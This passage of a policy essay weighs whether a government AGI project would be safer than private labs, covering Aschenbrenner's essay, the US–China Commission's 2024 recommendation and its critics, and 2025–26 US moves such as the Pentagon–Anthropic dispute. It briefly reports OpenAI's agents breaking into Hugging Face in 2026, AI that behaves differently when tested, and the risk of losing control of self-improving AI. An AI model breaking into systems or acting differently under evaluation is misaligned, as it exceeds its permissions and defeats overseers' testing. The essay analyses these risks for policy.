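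Secrecy also biases the sample in the other direction, by hiding accidents. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events* describes Sverdlovsk as the only well-documented accident in a state biological weapons program since 1975, but describes several others as nearly certain. As an invented example, suppose that secret and open programs each had ten disasters, and that historians found all ten in the open programs but only three in the secret ones. Secret programs would then look less than a third as dangerous, even though they were equally dangerous.

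The causes of the harm at Mayak are also hard to separate, because in its early years the plant combined extreme haste, dictatorship, total secrecy and the poverty of a country that had just lost more than 20 million people in a war. Any of these could have made it more dangerous. Its later history suggests that secrecy alone did not determine the level of harm, because workers' average doses began to fall after 1953, long before the secrecy ended. In the last two decades covered by *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation*, they were at most 5 millisieverts a year. But this improvement mainly protected the workers. People living nearby were later exposed to fallout from an explosion in 1957 and to radioactive dust in 1967.

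### What separates the good records from the bad

Ownership is a poor guide to which of these programs were safe. States ran both the best program and some of the worst, and a private firm had the deadliest accident. Secrecy is a somewhat better guide, since the longest-lasting harm happened where secrecy was most complete, but Rickover's program was secret too.

Independent inspection fits the record best, provided that the inspectors can stop work. Mayak and Compound 19 had no such inspectors, and Bhopal's inspectors left the plant running. The Navy's inspectors were less independent than an outside agency because they belonged to the same program as its engineers, but they did not depend on the people they inspected and could take a reactor out of service. The congressional visitors to Europe were even more independent of the program they inspected, and they got a dangerous practice changed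 within two years.

Openness about accidents lets people protect themselves and lets engineers elsewhere avoid the same mistake, and it does not require disclosing designs. Soviet officials could have told villagers to stop drinking from the Techa without revealing how to build a bomb, and could have told Sverdlovsk's doctors to treat everyone downwind of the compound. The Navy helped prevent reactor accidents by sharing fault reports among its own crews, but people who live near a secret site also need to be warned.

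A government AGI project could copy both practices while keeping its model weights secret. It could give resident inspectors authority to halt a training run, and let outsiders publish what went wrong, as METR did after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Matching Rickover's results would be harder. Engineers understood the main ways his machines could fail, and his inspectors checked the machines against written standards that changed slowly. Nobody yet has such standards for an AI that may behave differently when tested.

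## Aschenbrenner's case for a government AGI project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the best-known advocate of an American AGI project, does not expect the government to run one well. He was on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, and later founded an investment firm focused on AGI, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). In June 2024 he published "Situational Awareness", a 165-page essay on the coming decade of AI. In one chapter, *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the government will be late and clumsy, as it was with the atomic bomb, when the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000. He writes that he would almost never favor heavy state involvement in industry, but he makes an exception for superintelligence because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

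Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence will decide who holds military power. He says companies can't keep it from foreign spies, and that no private chief executive should have that much power. He thinks a government project could guard the model weights, put them under constitutional control, and keep a lead over China long enough to leave time for safety work.

Aschenbrenner's main claim is that officials will take charge of AGI development once they see what AI can do, whatever anyone recommends. He calls this claim descriptive, but he plainly also recommends that they take charge, and an accurate forecast would not show that doing so was wise.

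### The forecast so far

Aschenbrenner compares the change he expects to the weeks in early 2020 when the United States went from ignoring Covid to shutting down. He expects the mood in Washington to become somber around 2026 or 2027, perhaps after an AI has helped novices make bioweapons or has hacked critical systems on its own. The government project would be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and superintelligence would arrive by 2030.

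Aschenbrenner did not think a government project required nationalization. The leading companies might merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture with cloud providers and the government, and deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing does. Democratic allies, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, would join. Companies could pursue civilian uses once the most dangerous period was over. If the merger left no other American developer able to compete, it would create a centralized project.

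No such merger had happened by late 2026, though most of the period in which he expected it was still ahead. In a personal blog post, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) checked the essay's predictions as of May 2026 and found that most of the technical ones had come true or were on track. For example, Aschenbrenner expected AI to master a graduate-level science test within a generation or two of models. Claude 3 Opus scored 60% on it when he wrote the essay, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview later scored 94%. The political predictions were much less accurate. Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, the democracies had not formed a coalition, and Washington had loosened its controls on chip exports.

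The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 looks something like the warning Aschenbrenner had in mind, but alarm doesn't have to lead to a government project. After Meta's AI chief warned about superintelligence, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, Common Dreams reported. *IV. The Project* says little about the possibility that a frightened Congress would want to stop development. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts Aschenbrenner's premises about the technology and its military importance but denies that a state takeover must follow.

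### Would a lead decide a war?

In another chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what better technology can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000.

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per calendar year, a lead of two or three years would open a gap as wide as the one in the Gulf War. America's current lead of about seven months over China would amount to only about six years of weapons development. He thinks a few months might still be enough, because the first superintelligence might cripple an enemy's forces by hacking them before anyone built new weapons.

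China also has nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not. Aschenbrenner suggests that better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors. He cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which defenders reportedly stopped 99% of 300 missiles. At that rate, three of 300 nuclear warheads would get through, so a government would need a far better defense before it could safely start a war. The new weapons would also take time to build and test, and the rival would see this happening.

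Governments, including those that are behind, will act on a fair chance that the premise is true. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* describes imminent superintelligence as a threat to the power of everyone who isn't developing it. Aschenbrenner himself expects a strong temptation to attack rival data centers before the leader gains a permanent advantage. If he is right about the military stakes, an openly announced American project would give China a reason to consider such an attack.

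### Does security require a merger?

Aschenbrenner thought China could catch up by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms. In the decade before he wrote, China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He thought America's better algorithms might soon give it as much of an advantage as having a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, but that someone could explain the essential ideas in an hour's phone call. A thief who also got the model's weights could run the same AI without the American precautions.

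Aschenbrenner doubts that any company could withstand the full effort of Chinese intelligence. Keeping the model weights safe would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring, guarded data centers, and limits on researchers' freedom to leave. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further and claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier AI laboratory, though outsiders can't verify this. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a more cautious finding by the research organization RAND that stopping well-resourced states from stealing weights may be impossible without government help.

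Companies could get that help without merging. American arms makers compete for contracts while guarding secrets under government rules, and the state could likewise vet staff and protect data centers at several AI companies. A merger would reduce the number of sites to protect, but also put every company's best ideas within reach of a single spy. The Manhattan Project had most of the powers Aschenbrenner wants, and men working at its central laboratory still gave the Soviets the bomb's design. This premise supports a large government role in security more than it supports a single project.

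### Would the chain of command limit a president?

Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine Elon Musk in command of the nuclear arsenal. A chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and would not need employees' cooperation because AI would have replaced most of them. Aschenbrenner has little faith in the companies' safeguards, which he says collapsed the first time anyone tested them. Dubach takes this to refer to OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, when the board fired Sam Altman, about 700 employees threatened to resign, and Altman returned within five days.

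The Constitution has a much longer record. Aschenbrenner points out that the American military could already seize power if it wanted to. He says Americans guard against this with courts, elected politicians, and generals who refuse illegal orders, not by letting companies own nuclear weapons. He wants Congress involved from the start, unlike in the 1940s, and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials.

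This is persuasive as a comparison between a president and a chief executive. But the chain of command limits a president only if the people in it can refuse orders, and AI could replace them in a government project as easily as in a company. *The Free World Must Prevail* warns that a dictator's robot army could be "programmed to be perfectly obedient", removing the risk of coups or revolts, but an American robot army could be just as obedient to a president.

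Courts and Congress would still exist, but courts need officials to carry out their rulings, and senators have little control over a director after confirming them. As a partial safeguard, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress empower a board of technical experts to approve or reject new training runs and wider permissions for AI systems. Aschenbrenner left such questions open and complained that almost no one was working on them.

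Aschenbrenner also underrates the checks on a private company. A company is subject to a government, and he writes that federal officials would of course step in if a company built superintelligence tomorrow. A company can also sometimes check the government. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, because its chief executive objected to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government blacklisted Anthropic, and OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon hours later, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*.

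The refusal therefore did the Pentagon little harm. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports that Altman promised OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal. But TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI cannot control Pentagon AI use, says Altman* (2026) reports that he also told his employees that decisions about military operations belonged entirely to the military. Companies like these are a weak check on a president, and a merger would leave no independent company to refuse.

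### Would anyone spend the lead?

Aschenbrenner expects the greatest danger during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do most AI research and improve very quickly. He writes that the United States would have no margin for caution if it led China by only two months, but that with a two-year lead it could "cash in" some of its advantage, perhaps by pausing for six months or moving much of its computing power to alignment research. Competing American companies would find this hard, because at least one would probably continue.

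In all the race models, a developer with a longer lead can take more care. A six-month pause would leave 18 months of a two-year lead, but only about one month of the present lead. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely, and the same pause would leave seven or eight months of that lead. Better secrecy might therefore make a pause feasible, but it would not by itself produce the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner wants.

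The project's leaders would also have to be willing to pause. If a lead of a few months could bring military dominance, every month of delay puts that dominance at risk, so Aschenbrenner's claim about war makes his claim about safety harder to believe. The leaders also might not know how far ahead they were. The Manhattan Project raced a German program that had mostly given up, and it carried on after Germany surrendered. In a hard case that Aschenbrenner describes, safety measurements look ambiguous, someone proposes a three-month delay, and then the leaders receive intelligence that China has stolen the weights. He is not confident that a government project would handle this competently, only that it would do better than startups.

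A project could commit to rules in advance. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether to centralize, proposes that developers make a positive case for safety at fixed checkpoints before continuing. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. A separate division would track foreign progress so that leaders would better know how much time they had. The project would also keep open the option of abandoning the attempt to build AGI quickly. Such rules would make it easier to use a lead for safety work, provided that the president could not suspend them whenever they became inconvenient.

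Aschenbrenner's plan ends with a bargain. Once China could see that it was going to lose, the United States would offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and stay out of Chinese affairs, and China would accept limits on its own AI. He calls a treaty before that point "fanciful", because either side could secretly break it and win within months. But the bargain would require China to trust a country that would soon be strong enough to break any promise. And if China accepted, whoever controlled the American AI would have no serious foreign rival, which is the situation that people who use the concentration-centered definition fear most.

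### Control without a merger

Convergence Analysis, a research organization, expects something less dramatic. Its *Soft Nationalization* (2024) predicts that Washington will tighten its control over AI companies step by step as its worries about national security grow. It lists 13 sets of policy levers, including these:

| Lever | Light use | Heavy use |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Monitoring of key data | Permanent government officials inside the company |
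| Development | Reports on large training runs | A ban on training above a set size |
| Compute | Reports on chips and clusters | State ownership of major clusters |
| Staff | Security clearances | Government employment, in the extreme by conscription |
| Ownership | A stake of 10–25% | A full buyout |

Convergence Analysis gives three reasons to doubt full nationalization. American officials credit private competition with the country's lead in AI. The AI labs' parent companies were worth more than $1 trillion each, and the chipmaker Nvidia about $3 trillion, so buying them would be very expensive. The government could also get most of what it wanted from smaller measures.

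One reader objected that this treats AI like a normal technology, and that a government frightened enough of superintelligence would find ways around the legal and financial obstacles. Convergence Analysis replied that owning AI companies is different from controlling them, and that officials mainly want control over uses such as weapons and hacking. Politicians might also need three to five years to become as worried as AI researchers, and would try smaller measures in the meantime. Events up to late 2026 fit the reply better, but they provide little evidence about the objection because it concerns an emergency that has not happened.

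The two forecasts overlap, since Aschenbrenner's joint venture could leave the companies in private hands. They differ mainly over whether the companies would merge. The Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense, might be enough on its own to end competition between them. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the government might be able to use it to claim so much compute that nobody outside its project could train a frontier model. It is unclear whether the government could do this without the approval of Congress or the courts.

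Smaller measures could also achieve some of what Aschenbrenner wants from a merger. If every large training run needed a license, the government could slow all American developers at once and use part of the national lead to work on safety. Aschenbrenner thinks regulation would be too slow when the situation changed every week. That is a good objection to fixed rules, but a weaker one to giving an official the power to stop a training run the same day.

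Soft nationalization also risks concentrating power, because a president could gain control of all the companies through contracts, licenses and private threats, without any public decision. Aschenbrenner's project would need trillions of dollars from Congress, so legislators would at least have a chance to set conditions.

Asked about nationalization while defending OpenAI's Pentagon deal on X on the last weekend of February 2026, Altman said that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, but that this did not "seem super likely on the current trajectory". Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal* included the prediction and his view that governments and AI companies should work closely together, but omitted his comment that a government project might be better. That comment is weak evidence that a government project would be safer,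 but it suggests that OpenAI might resist a merger less than Convergence Analysis expects. However, Altman has reportedly told his staff that he prefers an international inspectorate.

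## The US–China Commission's 2024 recommendation and its critics

Five months after Aschenbrenner published his essay, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) asked Congress for something that sounded much like his project. The commission advises Congress on how trade with China affects national security. Congress created it in 2000, around the time legislators were debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization. They approved closer trade but wanted someone to monitor China and the executive branch, as the commissioner Mike Kuiken explains in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*. The commission holds hearings and publishes an annual report, but it can't make law or fund its own proposals.

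### What the commission asked for

In November 2024, all 12 commissioners voted for USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners defined AGI as systems at least as good as people "across all cognitive domains", which is the usual definition, but added that it would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence. It is therefore unclear what the program would have to build to reach its goal.

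The commission recommended that Congress let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and fund them. It also recommended that the secretary of defense give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the top priority in the system that determines which orders American suppliers must fill first.

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, wrote in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that the government could not use that rating to seize anybody's property, but would get priority access to every Nvidia chip, space in existing data centers, electrical transformers, and the models themselves. Ball thought this came close to giving the government command over whatever resources it deemed necessary for AGI.

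Neither measure would clearly merge the companies. Unlike the Manhattan Project, this program would leave the work in private hands, with the government as a very large customer. If the government spread its contracts over several companies, they could keep racing each other with more money. If it chose one, the others would have to wait behind that company for chips, and the priority rating might create a monopoly that Congress never voted for. Multiyear contracts would also give legislators fewer chances to attach conditions or withdraw support.

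The commissioners proposed to fund a race to build AGI, but their recommendation contains nothing about safety. They did not propose tests that a system must pass, a way to keep control of it, or limits on what a president could do with it, and they did not say what would happen to the winner's AI.

### The case that China was racing

Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the 793-page report for evidence and found AGI mentioned only where the commissioners recommended building it. Ball found the same, although one chapter covers AI competition with China at some length. He suspected that some of the authors had inserted the recommendation to see how the public would react. He based this partly on the recommendation's odd wording, but he quoted "usurp" where the commission's published text has "surpass",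 which weakens that part of his case.

Lovely also found basic errors. The report refers several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and describes OpenAI as "a closed model". It also has a garbled sentence in which AI models "transmit algorithms" into text and images. One reader fairly objected that people can get such details wrong and still be right that AGI would matter enormously, but the errors suggest that nobody with technical knowledge checked the chapter behind the commission's leading proposal. The missing evidence that China is racing to build AGI is a more serious problem, because the United States has much less reason to race without a competitor.

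Lovely worried mainly about how the claim would spread. Reuters printed Helberg's remark unchallenged in a story of about 300 words, which far more people would read than the report. Lovely compared this to the "missile gap", the false alarm of the late 1950s over Soviet missiles. He noted that OpenAI's chief lobbyist had just begun to warn of a "compute gap".

Lovely cited the Chinese government's 2017 plan for AI as evidence of its stated aims. The plan set a goal of leading the world by 2030, with an industry worth 1 trillion yuan, and promised laws and ethical rules. He thought that looked like ordinary industrial policy. A seven-year-old public document is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024, and Lovely did not claim to have shown that they weren't racing. He argued that a commission proposing a militarized race should have been able to show that China was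 racing.

### Would government money speed anything up?

Ball doubted that the bomb was the right comparison. Armies depend on electricity and computers, but nobody thinks of their most fearsome weapons as essentially electrical, and a Manhattan Project for electricity would make little sense. If AGI is like electricity, a country would gain more from using it widely than from getting it first. Ball also wondered whether AGI would need $100 billion data centers and, if it did not, what the government would contribute. He asked who would lead the program, who would choose between the companies' technical approaches, whether the many foreign researchers at American AI companies could work on it, and whether the public would get to use the result. The government was also pursuing antitrust investigations of several companies it would need.

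Aguirre (2025) estimates in *Keep the Future Human* that the people and money already devoted to advancing AI equal a dozen Manhattan Projects. On that estimate, a government that paid for one more would increase the total by only about 8%. Aguirre, a physicist who wants governments to prevent AGI, would not welcome a faster program anyway, because he expects AGI to take power from whoever builds it.

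In 2025, Epoch AI reached a different answer by estimating how large a single training run could become. It assumed that the government would pool the country's AI chips and spend as large a share of national income as it had on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program. By the end of 2027, such a project might be able to carry out a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. Epoch AI thought the project might make a run of that size possible about two years earlier than it would otherwise be.

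The two estimates are compatible. The industry spreads its money over many companies and uses much of it to serve customers, whereas a national project could put a large share of the country's chips into one training run. If so, most of the speed would come from concentrating the chips, which the commission's two measures would not necessarily do. A bigger run would not guarantee AGI, because nobody knows how much compute AGI requires. If the estimate is right, safety researchers would have two years less before systems of that size arrived.

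### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the beliefs that motivate a race but argue that these beliefs make racing self-defeating. Their argument is about superintelligence rather than AGI, so it applies to the commission's program to the extent that the commissioners meant the second half of their definition.

They argue that a race makes sense only on two assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. For that, it would have to be able to defeat a nuclear deterrent and arrive as a sudden leap, since rivals would keep up or intervene in time if progress were gradual. The second is that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival.

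Given those assumptions, a nuclear-armed rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project finished. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not attack. It might not realize what was at stake, but then it would not be racing the United States. The Americans might hide their progress, but the data centers, power use and staff would be hard to conceal. Or China might hold off because it thought it could win, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no lead to use for safety work. Chinese spies who stole the research would shrink the American lead, but keeping them out would give China more reason to attack.

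Katzke and Futerman also argue that anyone who expects AI to give its owner a decisive advantage should think loss of control likelier, and worse, than someone who doesn't. An AI that can defeat the world's armies can also defeat its owner's army. Such an advantage probably requires very rapid improvement, perhaps because AI has begun to improve itself, and methods for controlling one system may not work on a successor many times more capable. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely loss of control is.

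Katzke and Futerman argue that even a project that avoided war and kept control of its AI could end American democracy, because the few people in charge would have the same advantage over other Americans that the United States had over other countries. They agree that a world led by a democratic United States would be better than one led by China, but they doubt that the country would stay democratic after building AGI quickly and in secret.

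They conclude that the two governments face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does. They illustrate it with made-up payoffs. In this version the American payoff comes first in each pair. (The paper's own table fits its argument only if the second player's payoff comes first.)

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
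| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let p be the chance that China holds back. The United States' expected payoff is 10p if it also holds back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, if it races. Holding back is better when 10p > 1 + p, or when p is above 1/9 (about 11%), so inspectors would not need to be close to certain that China was complying.

The threshold is low because a lone racer's payoff is only 2. If the United States valued winning alone at 9, it would need to be more than 50% sure of Chinese restraint before holding back itself. If it valued winning alone above 10, it would race whatever China did, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race although both would prefer that neither did. The disagreement with Aschenbrenner is therefore largely about the value of winning. He expects the winner to keep control of its AI and to keep its constitution, while Katzke and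 Futerman consider winning less valuable because of the three dangers.

One of their own examples shows why a government might race even if it accepted much of this. In the example, building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it, while holding back carries a 20% chance that China builds it, which would lead to either loss of control or Chinese domination. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad would build it. An agreement that lowered the chance of a Chinese project from 20% to below 10% would reverse the decision.

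Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about such an agreement. They argue that arms control often fails because inspectors would learn too much about a country's other weapons, but that the huge data centers needed for superintelligence are visible from satellites, and a technology that doesn't yet exist isn't integrated into the rest of the economy. They concede that this would change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to do it with far less compute. Rendall and colleagues think that better algorithms will probably allow superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. A more immediate difficulty is that companies already train frontier models in large commercial data centers, so an inspector would have to tell a forbidden run from a permitted one in the same building.

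### Would rivals sabotage it?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes a related case against an AGI Manhattan Project. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect a state that sees a rival bidding for AI dominance to sabotage the attempt. The state might start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, then physically attack data centers if those failed. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They also warn, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

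A war game that Katzke and Futerman cite lends this some support, since players who were behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict, though they did not face the consequences of a real war. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that governments would attack. Leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. Cyberattacks might not stop a program, and bombing the other side's data centers over apparently harmless research would be extremely risky because the two leading AI countries both have nuclear weapons. They think an attack would become more plausible if one side's AI were plainly improving itself very fast, since the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

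Deterrence by sabotage also requires each side to know roughly how far the other has got. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. A government might therefore attack too late, or attack a program that was nowhere near superintelligence. A centralized project would be easier to find, and Katzke and Futerman note that one attack could do it more damage. Several companies with scattered data centers would be harder to stop, so keeping them separate would help AI development survive sabotage but weaken the threat of sabotage as a deterrent.

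### What China seems to want

Supporters of a race reply that China could otherwise take the lead. The commissioners described a Chinese political system that demands absolute loyalty to Xi Jinping and in which hardly anyone could dissuade him from risking war. If China got AGI first, one man might control it, which should worry people who use the concentration-centered definition at least as much as an American project would. Dario Amodei argued in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

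China might also be able to catch up quickly. Ball quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who thought in 2024 that China could build a gigawatt data center in about six months and gather its chips there, but had not yet tried. Ball took this as a warning that the United States might lose a contest between two state-run programs. Patel's remark also implies that China had no such program at the time.

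Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still saw no clear sign of a race to superintelligence. China wasn't keeping its AI research as secret as the superpowers had kept their nuclear programs, and its leaders weren't talking or acting, at least in public, as if they meant to get there first. The paper quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Washington has also been inconsistent, repeatedly loosening its limits on selling advanced chips to China.

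American committees have found plenty of Chinese ambition in AI, but of a different kind. In a joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described the free release of Chinese models as a deliberate, state-funded strategy to make other countries dependent on them. That strategy is hard to reconcile with a belief that the first AGI will determine who rules the world, because a government that believed this would have good reason to keep its companies' best work at home. The Chinese government could still start doing so later.

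The military evidence is more ambiguous, because an army can want better chips for drones and targeting without pursuing AGI. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026) reports the USCC's finding that the Chinese army is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips and that Chinese companies have used such chips remotely through data centers in countries such as Malaysia. The commission attributed China's shortage of computing power mainly to American export controls.

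China could still have a secret project. But if Katzke and Futerman are right that a project on this scale would be very hard to hide, the fact that nobody has pointed to one is some evidence that none exists.

### What became of the proposal

USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opens with a different priority from the previous year's, a new agency for "economic statecraft", which would combine offices that enforce export controls and sanctions. Later in the month the list was published, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up science with AI.

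The commission's next report, the *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), came out on November 18. It has a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to models, and another on how China turns data into an economic and military asset. Kuiken, by then the vice chair, had told Reuters in August that a national data strategy was "our most important recommendation", according to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026).

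The new report makes 30 recommendations, including protecting sensitive data, strengthening chip production and helping Taiwan withstand Chinese pressure, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *美國會報告：中國結合多重手段 加大對台施壓* (2026). Neither that site nor UA.News reported a renewed call for an AGI program. They covered only part of the report, so this doesn't prove that the commission dropped the idea, but AI policy researchers noticed the same proposal immediately in 2024.

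## How far Washington took control of AI companies in 2025 and 2026

By December 2026 the United States had no AGI program like the one the commission had recommended. But the White House had gained a good deal of influence over the AI companies, mostly through executive orders, contracts and voluntary agreements, with little help from Congress.

### The Genesis Mission

On November 24, 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, ordering the Department of Energy to build a computing platform for science. The platform would join the national laboratories' supercomputers to the government's scientific data, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), and scientists would use AI on it to plan experiments and feed the results back into the system. The administration's description of the mission as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", quoted in *Trump Executive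 Order Launches AI ‘Genesis Mission’* (Hendrix, 2025), is therefore misleading. An executive order can't appropriate money, so the size of the effort depends on what Congress gives the department.

The mission doesn't aim at AGI, merge any companies or forbid anyone to train a model. It also doesn't slow the companies down, and the order opens with the claim that America is in "a race for global technology dominance". The Energy Department gains power over public computers and data, but hardly any over private models. Still, a president who later wanted a single AGI project could put it in the national laboratories, which already have guarded sites and staff with security clearances.

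In December 2025 Trump signed another order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, except those that protect children. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July against freezing state AI laws for ten years, according to Excélsior's *Trump afirma que EU se opone a "cualquier forma de regulación estricta"*. Trump was therefore seeking through the courts much of what the Senate had refused him. If he succeeds, the states will lose power to the White House and the companies, and developers will have fewer safety rules to slow them down.

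### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

The administration made its harshest threat against Anthropic, which had held a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million since July 2025. The military used Anthropic's model, Claude, on classified networks. In early 2026, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on its two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Officials said they planned neither, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out.

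Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would either use the Defense Production Act to compel it or declare it a "supply-chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might exploit to sabotage American systems. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because one implied that the military could not do without Claude and the other that Claude was too dangerous to buy.

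The Defense Production Act clearly lets the president put defense orders ahead of others. It is much less clear whether he can use it to make a company sell on terms it has never offered, or retrain a model that refuses certain tasks. The Pentagon could argue that an AI company should have no more say over how the military uses its product than an aircraft maker has over targets. Anthropic could reply that a model without its restrictions is a different product, and that the Act is meant to speed up delivery of goods a company already makes. If a court accepted the Pentagon's argument, a president could, without merging the companies or passing a new law, use the same power on every AI company at once.

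When Anthropic refused, Hegseth chose the supply-chain label, so no court had to decide the question. Trump also told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. Still, by June officials had held early talks with both Anthropic and OpenAI about the government owning shares in the companies or splitting their profits, according to the R Street Institute.

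The dispute did not reduce racing, since OpenAI signed its own Pentagon deal within hours. It increased the president's power over how the military uses AI, because every other supplier saw that refusing could bring punishment. The Pentagon would have found it harder to punish a private company that had absorbed all its rivals, because there would have been no other supplier to turn to. A project owned by the government could not have refused at all.

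### Thirty days' notice

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order asking AI companies to let the government assess their frontier models for up to 30 days before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Until then, he had mostly been removing obstacles for the industry. The order is chiefly about hacking. National security agencies could get early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks, but companies may decline, and the government gets no authority to block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). The order also rules out mandatory licensing before release (The Standard, *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*).

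If every company accepted a month's delay, they would stay in the same order and each would have less reason to skip tests. But a company that declined would gain a month on its rivals. The review also comes after training, so a developer can work on its next model while officials examine the last one.

Under the order, the security agencies may know what a new model can break into up to a month before the owners of the vulnerable systems do. This helps the agencies warn hospitals and power companies, but it also gives them a small and temporary form of exclusive access, which would matter more if models improved a great deal in a month.

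### Shares for the public

The idea of federal shareholdings had several sources. In April, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that AI companies would start by donating stock. Industry estimates of the shareholdings ranged from 1% to 5%, according to Fortune (2026). In June, Trump said he would invite "12 or 15 executives" to discuss giving something back, and promised that "the public will become very rich".

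The 5% stake that OpenAI reportedly offered would have been worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation, according to a CNBC report that Mike Masnick quotes in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). That is a one-time sum of about $125 for each of some 340 million Americans. In the autumn, CoinGape still described federal stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic as a possibility.

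In June, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who votes with the Democrats, introduced a bill that would make the largest AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund. He put the fund's value at about $7 trillion. The president would nominate, and the Senate would confirm, seven people to run the fund and vote its shares on matters of public welfare, according to *Nazionalizzare metà delle big IA, due americani su tre sono d’accordo* (2026). Sanders also spoke of paying every American $1,000 a year. That would cost about $340 billion annually, so a $7 trillion fund would need to earn nearly 5% a year after inflation to keep its value.

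The two plans would affect racing differently. A government with 5% of every company would have little say in how they were run, but it would earn more when they grew faster, which would give officials a financial reason not to slow them down. With half the stock, the same seven people could vote for the same pause in each company, and no American developer would have to fear that another would carry on. Most of the benefit that supporters expect from a merger might then be available without one, at least within the country.

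But those seven people would also have more power over AI than any chief executive has today, and if the president could dismiss them freely, he would effectively hold that power himself.

### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

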